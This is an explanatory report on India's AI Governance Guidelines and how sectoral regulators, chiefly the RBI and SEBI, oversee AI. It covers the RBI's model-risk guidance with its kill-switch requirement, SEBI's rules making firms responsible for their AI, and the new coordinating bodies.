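# Sectoral regulators in India's AI Governance Guidelines: RBI, SEBI, ICMR and their coordination

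## Why India relies on existing regulators, and how they are to be coordinated

India has no single regulator for artificial intelligence (AI). Instead, public bodies oversee the use of AI in the fields they already oversee. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank, covers banks and other lenders. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) covers the securities markets, and the Indian Council of Medical Research (ICMR), a government research body, sets ethical expectations for AI in health research. The policy behind this arrangement is the *India AI Governance Guidelines* ("the Guidelines"), which the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), the lead ministry for AI, published on 5 November 2025.

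Ajay Kumar Sood, the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, unveiled the document in New Delhi that day, according to *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), a report by the public broadcaster News On AIR. The government's Press Information Bureau (2025) published the text with its announcement. Some later accounts wrongly date the Guidelines to India's February 2026 AI summit.

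The guidelines took about two years to draft. In 2023 the government set up an advisory group under the Principal Scientific Adviser, whose subcommittee wrote a draft report. MeitY published the draft in January 2025 and received more than 2,500 submissions. In July 2025 it appointed a drafting committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, to review the comments and write the final text. None of the committee's members came from the RBI, SEBI or any other sectoral regulator. Besides Ravindran, they came from MeitY and its IndiaAI programme, the telecommunications department, the government think tank NITI Aayog, a law firm and a software-industry think tank.

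The Guidelines have four parts. Part 1 sets out principles. Part 2 makes recommendations on infrastructure, capacity building, regulation, risk mitigation, accountability and institutions. Part 3 is an action plan with short-, medium- and long-term steps, and Part 4 gives practical advice to industry and to regulators. The principles, which the committee called sutras, come from an August 2025 report on AI in finance by a committee of the RBI (the FREE-AI report). Ravindran's committee adapted them for every sector:

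- Trust is the Foundation: without trust, innovation and adoption stall.
- People First: people keep final control over AI systems as far as possible.
- Innovation over Restraint: other things being equal, responsible innovation comes before caution.
- Fairness and Equity: AI should promote inclusion and must not discriminate.
- Accountability: developers and deployers answer for their systems according to function, risk and diligence.
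- Understandable by Design: users and regulators get explanations they can follow, as far as the technology allows.
- Safety, Resilience and Sustainability: systems withstand shocks, give early warning of faults and use resources sparingly.

### What binds and what does not

The Guidelines are not law. The *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026), a list of Indian AI documents up to 1 July 2026 by the law firm AZB & Partners, marks them as "Advisory". The distinction matters because Indian AI policy documents with very different legal force often cover the same ground in similar words.

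Statutes are binding, and so are the regulations that ministries and regulators make under them. For example, an online platform that ignores MeitY's rules on labelling AI-generated content, in force since 20 February 2026, can lose its legal protection against liability for what users post. Guidance and advisories set out what an authority expects of firms but carry no penalty of their own. A draft has no force until the authority adopts it. A committee's report, such as the FREE-AI report, is advice to the body that appointed the committee, which need not follow it.

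MeitY's advice to online platforms may soon become binding in practice. In March 2026 it published draft rules that would require platforms to follow its advisories and codes of practice. The penalty for not complying would again be the loss of that protection. AZB & Partners still listed the rules as a draft in July.

### The case for existing regulators

The Guidelines generally leave sectoral regulators to oversee the uses of AI in their fields, while the underlying technology stays unregulated. If two systems run on the same model, one scoring loan applicants and the other reading X-rays, the central bank oversees the lending, health authorities oversee the diagnosis, and nobody licenses the model. The drafting committee's survey of other countries described the British approach in much the same way, with existing regulators applying common principles. The European Union, by contrast,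 has a general AI Act that sorts systems by risk.

The committee's main argument is that existing law already covers many of the harms from AI. Its annexes match harms to statutes. The Information Technology Act and the criminal code apply to deepfakes that impersonate someone, the Consumer Protection Act applies to false advertising about an AI service, and the SEBI Act and the Banking Regulation Act apply to algorithmic trading that distorts a market. The committee therefore concludes that India needs no separate AI law "at this stage", given its current assessment of the risks.

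The committee's matching of AI risks to existing laws is incomplete. For the use of personal data to train models without consent, it relied on the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, which it said was not yet in force. For discrimination in hiring, it named four statutes, most of which protect particular groups, such as disabled people, transgender people, and the castes and tribes that the law lists for protection. The committee also identified gaps in the law. An AI model that analyses radiology images could reveal the sex of a foetus, which an Indian statute restricts because of sex-selective abortion, and the committee asked for a review of that statute. It called the need for a wider review of the law "urgent".

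The economic policy argument is as important in the Guidelines as the legal one. The committee wanted AI to spread quickly through the economy and feared that heavy compliance requirements would slow adoption. It therefore preferred to start with voluntary codes and standards, which would also provide evidence about what works. Some could later become mandatory, and sectoral regulators would then enforce them.

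The remaining reason is the regulators' expertise, which the committee implied more than argued. It noted that regulators had begun to adapt their own frameworks to the concerns of each field: financial stability in banking, market integrity in securities, reliability in telecom, and accountability in healthcare. The committee wanted a human in the loop at critical decisions, able to review or override an AI system's output before it takes effect. But no person can react in time in high-speed algorithmic trading, so it suggested circuit breakers and automated checks there. An economy-wide rule on human oversight would need exceptions like this, and the market's regulator is well placed to know where they belong.

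The government repeated this position in December, when the Press Information Bureau (2025) stated that the Guidelines do not permit unrestricted use of high-risk AI and that sectoral regulators remain responsible for enforcement within their legal mandates.

### Three objections

Regulators who know their own fields may still not understand AI, as the committee conceded. It wrote that officials and regulators "often do not have the technical grounding" to manage the risks of AI or oversee its deployment, and that they do not fully understand the supply chain of developers, deployers and users behind an AI product. It proposed training programmes, technical support from the AI Safety Institute (a recently founded government body for testing and research) and a master circular listing the laws that apply to AI. These are sensible remedies, but the committee did not estimate how much staff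 or money regulators would need. Although the policy depends on skills that many of its enforcers do not yet have, this does not by itself justify a new AI regulator, which would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts.

Harms that cross sectors, such as deepfakes and biased hiring software, are harder to assign to a regulator. The committee proposed a panel of experts to develop standards for tracing where content comes from, and asked the coordinating group described below to review the law on deepfakes. It gave hiring less attention. Its plan of institutions, which it called illustrative, includes the ministries of agriculture and education but not the labour ministry, so no one in the plan is assigned to monitor how employers use AI.

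The widest gap is that no sectoral regulator oversees the developers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. A bank, a broker and a hospital may all build on one company's model. Each answers to its own authority, and SEBI's rules already hold brokers and exchanges responsible for AI tools they buy from others. If the model has a flaw, several regulators may encounter it in the institutions they oversee, but none could order the developer to fix it.

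The committee proposed amending the Information Technology Act. The Act, which is more than two decades old, gives "intermediaries" immunity for content that others create, and it defines them broadly enough to include search engines and even cyber cafes. An intermediary keeps this immunity only if it does not select or modify what it transmits, so the committee doubted that the immunity covers many systems that generate content. It asked for clear legal definitions of developer, deployer and user, and for graded liability based on a party's function, the level of risk and how much care the party took. Until the Act is amended, developers would face voluntary commitments, requests for transparency reports and testing by the AI Safety Institute, which has no enforcement powers under the plan. The committee identified the problem accurately but left the supervision of model developers to a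 future amendment.

### Who is to do what

The Guidelines divide AI governance among four kinds of institution. Sectoral regulators monitor harms, give guidance and enforce the law in their own fields. In finance, the RBI and the Ministry of Finance share this role. MeitY has overall responsibility for AI policy and promotes adoption. The AI Safety Institute assesses risks, drafts standards and test methods, and advises the others. A small, permanent new AI Governance Group (AIGG) would coordinate policy across the government, with advice from a Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC).

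If a bank's loan-scoring model turned down too many applicants from one region, the RBI would investigate and act against the bank if it had broken a rule. If the RBI lacked a reliable test for such bias, the AI Safety Institute could develop one. Questions about the legal duties of the model's supplier would go to MeitY, because they depend on the Information Technology Act. If insurers had the same problem, the AIGG could bring the banking and insurance regulators to a common position.

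The committee also advised regulators to prioritise cases of real and present harm or threats to life and livelihood, to choose the least burdensome instrument that works, and to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless they judge them necessary. Regulators are free to depart from this advice, which puts the principle of Innovation over Restraint into practice.

The committee suggested that the AIGG coordinate policy across ministries and regulators, issue guidelines that hold firms to the law, oversee national AI initiatives, promote beneficial uses, and study new risks and gaps in the law. The Principal Scientific Adviser would chair it. The proposed members included five ministries and departments, the telecom regulator, the Competition Commission, the Data Protection Board, the RBI, SEBI, the ICMR and the University Grants Commission, which oversees higher education. None of the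 suggested functions would have let the AIGG overrule a regulator, so its influence would have rested largely on having the regulators as members.

Several other authorities have acted on AI within their remits. In March 2026 the Competition Commission published a note encouraging firms to audit their AI systems for anti-competitive effects; AZB & Partners class the note as advisory. In telecom, which the Telecom Regulatory Authority regulates, a government engineering centre has issued a voluntary standard for testing the fairness of AI systems. The insurance regulator relies on its general cybersecurity guidelines, which also cover AI used in underwriting and claims. The 2022 directions from CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, require organisations to report cyber incidents within six hours and keep logs for 180 days, but its April and May 2026 papers on AI-assisted hacking are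 advice.

### A shared record of incidents

Regulators also need shared information to coordinate, and the committee found that India lacked systematic data on harm from AI. It proposed a national database of AI incidents, using a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Under that definition, an incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as injury, damage to property or a violation of rights.

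Under the federated design, regulators and other authorised bodies may keep their own databases, and the national system would query them and collect their data. This requires every database to record incidents in the same format. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre has published a draft standard for such a format in telecom. Analysts would look for patterns in the combined reports, and policymakers would use the results to decide which risks need rules. The action plan schedules the groundwork for the short term and the working database for the medium term.

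Firms would report incidents voluntarily, under protocols that protect confidentiality and "without the threat of penalties", because a firm that expects a fine will keep quiet. But the RBI or SEBI might both hold the local database and have the power to punish the firm. The committee did not settle whether a regulator may open an investigation based on a voluntary report, and firms will want to know this before they file one. Voluntary reporting also makes the data harder to interpret, since a rise in recorded incidents could mean more harm or just more willingness to report. The committee kept complaints from the public separate, to be handled by the firms that deploy AI.

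### From the AIGG to the AIGEG

MeitY created the coordinating body on 13 April 2026, under a different name and with different members. It did so through an office memorandum, *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), which is an administrative document, not a statute.

| | AIGG, as proposed in November 2025 | AIGEG, as created in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Principal Scientific Adviser | Minister of Electronics and IT, with the minister of state as vice chair |
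| Ministries and departments | MeitY, Home Affairs, External Affairs, Science and Technology, Telecommunications | MeitY, Economic Affairs, Science and Technology, Telecommunications |
| Regulators and sectoral bodies | Telecom regulator, Competition Commission, Data Protection Board, RBI, SEBI, ICMR, University Grants Commission | None |
| Advisers and others | NITI Aayog, Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser | NITI Aayog, Principal Scientific Adviser, Chief Economic Adviser, National Security Council Secretariat |

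MeitY gave the AIGEG the functions of the proposed AIGG almost word for word, including the duty to coordinate policy across "sectoral regulators", and added economic tasks. The AIGEG is to draw up a roadmap for AI deployment over the next decade, assess effects on jobs in advance, and sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer".

The AIGEG sorts AI uses by readiness: whether the necessary data, skills and legal framework exist, and whether the labour market can absorb the change. Risk of harm is not a separate criterion. A credit-scoring tool could rate well on readiness and still treat some borrowers unfairly, a problem the RBI would be expected to notice. The order also leaves the effect of the labels open, and does not require a regulator to stop a use marked "defer" or to allow one marked "deploy".

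Nadkarni, in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a column for the privacy association IAPP, called the regulators' exclusion from the AIGEG a notable gap that had raised questions about how comprehensive the structure was. IndiaAI, the government's AI portal, comes closest to an official answer in its account of the new group, which says that individual regulators keep their "domain-specific roles". That addresses worries about lost powers, but not the critics' objection that a body charged with coordinating the regulators has none of them as a member. The Secretary for Economic Affairs, a Finance Ministry official, gives finance an indirect voice, but health lacks even that because neither the health ministry nor the ICMR has a seat. The AIGEG may well consult regulators informally.

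The expert committee does not fill the gap either. MeitY set up the TPEC later in April to advise the AIGEG, which sets the strategic direction, according to News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026). Nadkarni's list of TPEC members includes the MeitY secretary as chair, industry associations, and academics such as Ravindran, but no regulator. By early December 2026 the government appeared to have announced neither a meeting of the AIGEG nor a change in its membership.

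### The turn towards an AI law

The premise that India needs no separate AI law has weakened. In April, Aryan (2026) reported in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* that officials expected the AIGEG to push for one legal framework for all AI companies operating in India, including developers of language models. Such a framework would address the largest gap in sectoral regulation. Kumar (2026) reported in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* that S. Krishnan, the MeitY secretary who wrote the foreword to the Guidelines, said in July that rules under existing laws had dealt with the initial concerns but that "we may need to make a new law".

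On 8 October the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, went further and promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). Two weeks later he said that the risks of AI now warrant a law. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) contrasted this change of position with the government's statement to parliament the previous December. The paper is late, and MeitY has attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026), published on 6 December.

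In his October remarks, Vaishnaw named banking, finance and insurance among the sectors adopting AI fastest, but set out no obligations for them. A law aimed at model developers could leave the RBI and SEBI in charge of the firms they supervise today. A law that also covered companies deploying AI would put a second set of duties on banks and brokers, and someone would have to decide which rules take precedence.

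## Reserve Bank of India: from the FREE-AI report to guidance on model risk

The RBI supervises most of India's lenders. These include commercial banks, co-operative banks, public development-finance institutions and non-banking financial companies (NBFCs), which lend without a banking licence. The RBI also oversees payment firms, credit bureaus and the companies that buy bad loans.

The RBI's rules have traditionally been neutral about technology, so a lender has the same duties whether a clerk or an algorithm makes a decision. The rules therefore partly cover AI. The digital lending rules, for example, require lenders to assess a borrower's creditworthiness in a way that auditors can check. How the rules apply to outsourcing is less clear. The RBI committee reasoned that a bank that buys an AI model and runs it in its own operations has not outsourced anything, so its ordinary internal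 controls apply. If the bank hires a firm that uses AI to provide a service, the outsourcing rules do apply, but they did not explicitly cover AI.

The RBI announced the committee on 6 December 2024 and set it up on 26 December, according to the press release RBI's *Report of the Committee to develop a Framework for Responsible and Ethical* (2025). It was asked to encourage responsible innovation in AI while protecting consumers. Pushpak Bhattacharyya, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, chaired it. The other seven members included officials from MeitY and the RBI, a lawyer, and executives of HDFC Bank and Microsoft India, but nobody from a consumer organisation. Ravindran, who later led the drafting of the Guidelines, was also a member, which helps explain why the Guidelines adopted the committee's seven sutras.

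The RBI published the committee's FREE-AI report on 13 August 2025. Its 26 recommendations are advisory, so banks are not required to follow them.

### What the surveys found

The committee drew on two RBI surveys from the first half of 2025. The supervision department sent a short questionnaire to 612 institutions that held close to 90% of the sector's assets. The fintech department questioned 76 banks, NBFCs and technology firms in more depth, then interviewed the technology or digital chiefs of 55 of them.

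Only 127 of the 612 institutions, or 20.8%, used AI or were developing it, even though the survey counted simple rule-based systems that do not learn from data as AI. Among urban co-operative banks, none of the smallest and fewer than 10% of the larger ones did. The share among the 171 NBFCs was 27%. Because big banks were the most likely to use AI, the share of customers whose bank uses it is probably well above a fifth.

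These institutions had 583 AI applications running or in development. Customer support accounted for 15.6% of them, credit underwriting for 13.7% (about 80 applications), sales and marketing for 11.8% and cybersecurity for 10.6%. The committee described these functions as typically lower in risk. That is hard to accept for underwriting, since the committee had earlier named credit approval as a high-stakes use.

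Interest in generative AI was wider. Of the 76 institutions in the second survey, 67% were exploring at least one use, mostly through experiments such as internal chatbots. They hesitated to offer generative AI to customers because of sensitive data, possible bias and outputs they could not explain.

Few of the institutions that used AI had strong controls over it:

| Control | Share of AI-using institutions |
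|---|---|
| Periodic retraining of models | 37% |
| Checks for bias and fairness | 35% |
| Human in the loop | 28% |
| Monitoring for drift, when data or a model's performance changes over time | 21% |
| Audit logs | 18% |
| Tools that show which factors drove an output | 15% |
| Regular audits | 14% |
| Real-time monitoring of performance | 14% |
| Protocols for reducing bias | 10% |

The bias checks took place only during development. About a third of respondents had some board-level framework for overseeing AI, and a quarter had a formal process for dealing with AI failures. All these figures are self-reported, and they do not separate marketing tools from credit models, so they cannot show how many of the riskier systems lacked controls. Still, fewer than one in five institutions had audit logs, so many would struggle to reconstruct why a model had refused a particular customer.

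### From principles to recommendations

The committee grouped its 26 recommendations under six pillars. Three of these, infrastructure, policy and capacity, are meant to promote innovation, and the other three, governance, protection and assurance, to limit risk. The pillars connect the sutras, which are too general for a bank to act on, with specific measures. For instance, Innovation over Restraint supports a testing environment under the infrastructure pillar, and Accountability supports a board-approved policy under governance.

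That board-approved policy would probably bring the most change to a typical bank. It would set out who is accountable for AI systems, how much risk the bank accepts and how it controls a model from development to retirement. Many banks had left these questions to existing IT and privacy policies, but directors would have to decide them under the recommendation. The committee attached a suggested outline, which would help smaller lenders.

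Banks would also report AI incidents to their regulator, and the committee drafted a sample form. A bank's own auditors could examine most AI systems, and independent outside auditors would examine complex or high-risk ones. Banks would add AI-related checks to their existing procedures for approving new products.

The main change for customers would be knowing when they are dealing with AI. The committee also thought it desirable for banks to give customers a way to question and challenge AI decisions. This matters most to someone refused a loan, who may otherwise not know that a model was involved.

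Other measures need action from the RBI or the government because no single bank could provide them. The committee proposed shared infrastructure to give firms access to data and computing power, and an innovation sandbox, a controlled environment for developing and testing AI systems. It pointed to Hong Kong, where the monetary authority lets banks try out generative AI with technical help and feedback from supervisors. Outlook Business' *RBI Panel Proposes 26-Point Framework to Build AI in Financial Sector* also lists a proposed incentive fund. These measures address needs raised in the surveys, in which smaller institutions cited high costs and asked for somewhere cheap and secure to experiment.

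### Leniency for a first error

The committee's most contested proposal was that supervisors be lenient when an AI system causes a first-time or one-off error, provided the bank had taken proper precautions such as audits and adversarial testing. The bank would still be liable for customers' losses, and it would lose this leniency if it repeated the breach, was grossly negligent or failed to fix a known problem.

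The argument for leniency is that many AI systems are probabilistic, so even a careful bank cannot predict every output. If supervisors punished each unexpected error as they would a deliberate breach, banks might avoid useful systems or hide their failures. Leniency would also support incident reporting, since a bank has little reason to volunteer information that leads to a fine.

It is unclear what counts as one error. A flawed scoring model can turn down thousands of people before anyone notices, and a generous reading would treat all those refusals as a single first-time error. The committee's conditions help only if supervisors can establish what the bank knew and when, which requires logs and monitoring that most institutions lacked.

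The Guidelines considered the proposal but did not adopt it as general policy. They leave enforcement to each regulator and state that the rule of law remains paramount. The RBI may therefore respond mildly to an honest mistake, but the Guidelines do not guarantee banks leniency or exempt them from existing law. The committee separately proposed lighter compliance for low-risk AI that widens access to finance. This proposal is easier to defend because the RBI could set the conditions before anyone is harmed.

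### From credit models to all models

The RBI began work on model risk before it set up the committee. Model risk is the risk of loss or harm from a model that is wrong or wrongly used. On 5 August 2024 the RBI issued draft principles for models used in credit, such as those that score borrowers, set loan prices or estimate losses. Lenders would have needed a board-approved policy, and the board's risk committee would have had to approve their models. The Statesman's *RBI asks fintech firms, digital payment cos to ensure responsible innovation* called the document a circular, as if it were already in force. PSU Watch's *RBI proposes regulatory principles for management of model risks in credit* correctly called it a proposal.

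Almost two years later the RBI replaced it with a much wider draft. The press release, RBI (2026), presented the new text of 24 June 2026 as a successor to both the 2024 draft and the FREE-AI report, and invited comments until 24 July. The new draft, RBI's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), covers every model a regulated entity uses in any part of its business, whether the entity built or bought it. The Data Security Council of India, an industry body, welcomed the draft in DSCI's *Brief on RBI’s Draft Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management* (2026) and considered the provisions on AI and machine learning the most critical.

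The RBI's draft defines a model broadly, to include any tool that processes inputs into results with a material effect on decisions. The RBI gave the example of a spreadsheet for pricing loans, which is not a model when it serves as a basic calculator but becomes one when the lender uses it to set borrowers' rates. A small co-operative bank with no AI may have such a spreadsheet, and would need someone independent of the people who built or use it to validate it. The draft lets firms scale their effort to their size and risk, but it exempts no model from validation.

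The draft adopts several of the committee's ideas. Boards would approve a framework for managing models, including AI. Customers would be told when they are interacting with an AI system and could ask for a person instead. Banks would test customer-facing and generative models by deliberately trying to make them fail. The draft omits other ideas. Banks would review incidents and near misses internally but would not have to report them to the RBI, and there is no provision for leniency. The draft instead tells lenders not to use "any model that harms consumer", which, taken literally, would rule out almost any credit model that ever makes a mistake.

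### The shutdown requirement

The proposal for a "kill switch" attracted the most attention. ThePrint's *A human firmly in the loop* (2026) reported that the RBI wanted lenders to build one into every AI system they use. Business Today's *RBI wants banks to have an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) described a rule that no AI model should operate unless the bank can shut it down immediately.

The draft guidance lists ways to override, suspend or deactivate a model, "including kill-switch arrangements", among the human oversight safeguards banks should have. It sets no time limit for a shutdown and does not specify who may order one. Banks should also have people supervise models and periodically review their outputs for anomalies.

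A switch is useful only if the bank can carry on without the model, so the draft calls for fallback arrangements, such as manual processing or a substitute model. It also addresses the risk that human supervisors will trust a machine too readily or tire after many decisions. Supervisors need enough expertise to challenge an output, and the bank should review how often and how well they intervene.

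### The guidance of 3 December 2026

The RBI issued the final guidance on 3 December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026), it closely follows the June draft, applying to the same kinds of institution and keeping the main duties. These include independent validation of bought-in models, approval of high-risk models by the board's risk committee, and maintaining the ability to override or deactivate AI systems. The guidance also replaces a chapter on credit risk models in a 2002 RBI guidance note.

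The document is official guidance, so it carries more weight than the committee's advice but less than the RBI's binding Directions. The June text stated that the Directions prevail in any conflict, and it set out what a lender "should" do without attaching penalties. EconoTimes reported nothing to suggest that the RBI had changed this. RBI supervisors will probably still judge banks against the guidance, and a bank that departs from it will need a good explanation.

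It is less clear when banks must be ready. The 2024 draft would have given lenders three months. The June draft contained neither a start date nor a transition period, and EconoTimes mentioned neither in its report on the final text. A large bank with hundreds of models to list and validate could need much longer than three months. The RBI has said that further requirements specific to AI may follow, but has given no timetable.

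### AI agents

The June draft never mentions AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task by taking a series of actions with little supervision. One objection to the draft is that it overlooked them, but some of its provisions would still apply. Its definition of a model is wide enough to include many agents, and a bank must consider a system's autonomy when assessing its risk. The safeguards for human override and for connections to outside software are also relevant.

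These provisions mainly address models that produce an output for the bank to use. An agent can also move money or change a customer's records. Confirming that its answers are accurate reveals little about what it will do with access to the payment system, and switching it off does not reverse a payment it has already made. Guidance for agents would need to cover, for example, which accounts they may use, how much they may spend without approval and what record they keep of each step. The objection is therefore right that the draft lacks these details, though the draft partly covers agents. EconoTimes' account of the December guidance does not mention agents either.

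The guidance covers only models that the regulated entity uses, so it does not cover AI agents that customers bring themselves. RBI Deputy Governor Swaminathan J. discussed such an agent in a speech that the RBI published on 7 December, four days after the guidance came out, according to Prokerala's *Protect customers in era of agentic AI, RBI Dy Governor urges banks* (2026). In his example, a customer asks an AI assistant to analyse the month's spending, and the assistant uses the customer's real credentials to make a payment that the customer never intended. Swaminathan asked how a bank's monitoring system could tell this from an ordinary transaction, and whether accountability would stay clear as machines gain autonomy.

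### An example: buying a credit-scoring model

TechRadar's *India central bank head says AI can approve loans* reported in August 2026 that the RBI's governor, Sanjay Malhotra, has argued that AI can approve loans that people would have refused. To illustrate the guidance, suppose a bank with this aim buys a machine-learning model from a vendor to score applicants for personal loans, and automatically refuses those below a certain score. The main steps below are in the December guidance as EconoTimes describes it, and the finer details come from the June draft.

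The bank examines the vendor's credibility, the model's method and the data behind it before signing the contract. The contract should give the bank enough technical documentation to validate the model, and give both the bank and the RBI the right to audit it. If the vendor keeps important information secret, the bank should identify and reduce the resulting risks, for instance by using the score only for small loans. The bank also adds the model to its inventory, since it should not use any model that isn't listed there.

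The bank then assigns a risk tier, using a method its board has approved. It considers how much the model matters to its business and customers, how hard the model is to understand, and how much the bank relies on it to make decisions without human review. Because this model refuses people without such review, it belongs in the high tier. It would belong there even if its design were simple, because low complexity should not offset a large effect on customers.

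People who did not build the model and do not own or use it then validate it. The vendor's certificate is not enough. The validators could run the model on past loans that the vendor never saw and compare its predictions with what borrowers repaid. They should also test it with unusual or manipulated inputs and check whether it treats some groups of customers unfairly. A model that performed well on salaried workers in large cities may do badly with farmers, whose income is seasonal.

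The validators' report goes to the board's risk management committee, which must approve any high-risk model before the bank deploys it. The committee might limit the model to certain loans or send it back for changes. Even if this model were in a lower tier, the committee would watch it more closely, because the draft calls for enhanced oversight of everything bought from third parties.

Once the model is running, loan officers need the authority to override it and enough knowledge to do so sensibly. The bank might send borderline refusals to an officer and have staff review a sample of the rest. If refusals suddenly doubled in one state, the bank could suspend the model and return to manual assessment while it looked for the cause. The bank remains accountable for the outcome even if the vendor's software is at fault.

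The bank reviews the model's risk tier at least once a year, and the board's committee examines the results. Some events should prompt an earlier review. If the vendor releases an update that materially changes the model, the bank validates and approves it again. If the risk exceeds what the board accepts, the bank must add controls, restrict the model or retire it, and report this to the committee. The bank keeps a retired model in its inventory for at least ten years so that it can still answer questions about old decisions.

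The rejected applicant gets less from this process than the FREE-AI committee wanted. In the June draft, the duty to disclose AI use applies to models that interact with customers, and the provision on complaints refers to "consumer facing models". A scoring model behind an application form may fall under neither. The bank could then follow every step above without telling the applicant that a model had made the decision.

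## Securities and Exchange Board of India: rules on responsibility and the pending AI guidelines

SEBI regulates India's stock exchanges, brokers, mutual funds, investment advisers and other securities firms. Since February 2025 its regulations have made these firms legally responsible for the AI they use. These provisions are binding law, unlike the RBI's December 2026 guidance, but they are only a few lines long and do not explain how to test or supervise an AI system. SEBI proposed detailed guidelines on testing and supervision in June 2025, but did not appear to have issued them by early December 2026.

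| Date | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Circulars requiring firms to report their AI systems | Binding |
| February 2025 | Regulations on responsibility for AI | Binding |
| June 2025 | Consultation paper on responsible use of AI | Proposal |
| April 2026 | Framework for algorithmic trading by retail investors | In force |
| May 2026 | Circular on AI tools that find software flaws | Titled an advisory, but partly worded as mandatory |
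| Promised during 2026 | Guidelines on responsible use of AI | Not yet issued |

### From reporting to responsibility

SEBI's AI rules began in January 2019, when it required brokers, and then exchanges, clearing corporations and depositories (which hold shares in electronic form), to report their AI systems. It extended the requirement to mutual funds in May. The rules covered AI that firms advertised as part of a product and AI they used internally for compliance or management. Mutual funds also had to describe their safeguards against abnormal behaviour, according to Dewan's August 2026 column *AI Roulette*, which misdates the mutual fund circular to 2025.

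In December 2024, SEBI summarised the reported uses of AI for its board in *Assigning responsibility for the use of artificial intelligence tools*. Brokers used AI to execute orders, check customers' identities and look for money laundering. Exchanges and similar institutions used it for surveillance and risk management, and had begun to review documents with generative AI. Mutual funds used it to run chatbots and sort customers into groups. The summary contains no counts or error rates, so it shows the range of uses but not how heavily firms depended on them.

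SEBI concluded that AI had spread to firms' core operations and their dealings with investors, and that firms would take deploying it more seriously if they had to answer for it. It published draft rules in *Proposed amendments with respect to assigning responsibility* (2024) on 13 November 2024 and allowed 15 days for comments. The board approved the proposal the next month, according to the law firm Fox Mandal. The legal news service SCC Online reports that the final regulations were notified on 6 February 2025 and took effect on 10 February. SEBI removed the public's comments from the published board paper as confidential, so outsiders cannot tell what firms objected to.

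The draft applied only to tools that SEBI had specified as AI or machine learning. The final text drops this condition, and the remaining definition "may include any application or software program". SEBI therefore doesn't need to keep a list up to date, but a firm may struggle to tell which of its ordinary software counts as AI.

### What a firm answers for

Under the *Securities and Exchange Board of India (Intermediaries) (Amendment) Regulations, 2025*, a firm that uses AI is "solely responsible" for the privacy, security and integrity of investors' data, for any AI output it relies on or deals with, and for complying with the law. This applies whether the firm built the tool or bought it, and however widely it uses it. The rule covers everyone registered with SEBI as an intermediary, and the managers of mutual funds, alternative investment funds and property and infrastructure trusts.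 The *Securities Contracts (Regulation) (Stock Exchanges and Clearing Corporations) (Amendment) Regulations, 2025* contain a parallel rule for exchanges and clearing corporations, and the board approved another for depositories.

If a broker buys a chatbot and a flaw in the vendor's software exposes clients' account details, the broker answers to SEBI for the leak. Because the rules make the broker "solely" responsible, it cannot shift the blame to the vendor with SEBI, though it can presumably still claim its losses from the vendor under their contract. SEBI may take any action it thinks fit, including suspending or cancelling a firm's registration. IANS's *AI use by SEBI-regulated entities remains their responsibility for using tools* (2026) reports that SEBI's chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, repeated in August 2026 that firms remain "fully responsible" for tools they build or buy.

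Dewan asked on what basis AI could be accountable for the investment advice it gives. The regulations avoid that problem by making the firm accountable, but they set no standard of care. A broker that tested a model for months is as responsible for a bad output as one that installed it overnight, and the rule has no equivalent of the leniency for first errors that the RBI's committee proposed. SEBI can consider a firm's precautions when choosing a penalty, but firms have no way of knowing which precautions will count.

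### The June 2025 proposals

The consultation paper, SEBI's *Guidelines for Responsible Usage of AI/ML in Indian Securities Markets*, would fill much of this gap. SEBI issued it on 20 June 2025 and took comments until 11 July. A working group had heard from exchanges, brokers and mutual funds and studied foreign rules. Several of its proposals closely follow a 2021 report by the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global association of securities regulators. The paper has five principles:

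- **Governance:** A senior manager with technical knowledge would oversee the firm's AI, supported by a skilled internal team. The firm would keep fallback plans and logs detailed enough to reconstruct events. People who had no part in developing a system would audit it, and SEBI would receive their findings and regular accuracy results.
- **Disclosure:** Firms would tell customers when AI may directly affect them, for example in algorithmic trading, portfolio management or advice. They would explain the product's purpose, risks, limitations, accuracy and fees in language that customers can understand.
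- **Testing:** Firms would test models away from the live market, in both calm and stressed conditions, and then run them on live data before relying on them. Monitoring would continue after launch, and firms would store inputs and outputs for at least five years.
- **Fairness:** Models should not favour one group of clients over another. Firms would check the quality of their data and remove biases from it.
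- **Data protection and security:** Firms would need a clear policy on both, and would report breaches and technical glitches to SEBI.

Law firms' commentaries focused on the practical burden of compliance. Mondaq's *SEBI's consultation paper on AI/ML guidelines* highlighted the need for skilled internal teams, independent audits and regular reports to SEBI. A large exchange can afford these more easily than an investment adviser with three employees, but the consultation paper makes no allowance for a firm's size.

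Some of the requirements would also be hard to meet as written. SEBI wants outcomes to be "explainable, traceable and repeatable", but it concedes in an annex that generative models are generally difficult to explain, and a language model can give different answers to the same question. Storing each answer would make it traceable but not repeatable. Accuracy is easy to measure for a model that reads identity documents, but much harder for one that recommends investments, since the results may take years to emerge. The fairness principle also needs refinement, because an adviser ought to treat a retired client differently from a 25-year-old, and SEBI would have to explain which differences are unfair.

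### Where the lighter tier ends

SEBI proposed fewer requirements for AI that does not directly affect customers, such as tools for internal compliance, surveillance and cybersecurity. Firms would not have to disclose these uses, apply the fairness principle or put a senior manager in charge. They would still have to follow all the testing rules, including five years of data storage, and send SEBI accuracy results. This would still be a fair amount of work for a small firm with one tool for detecting malware.

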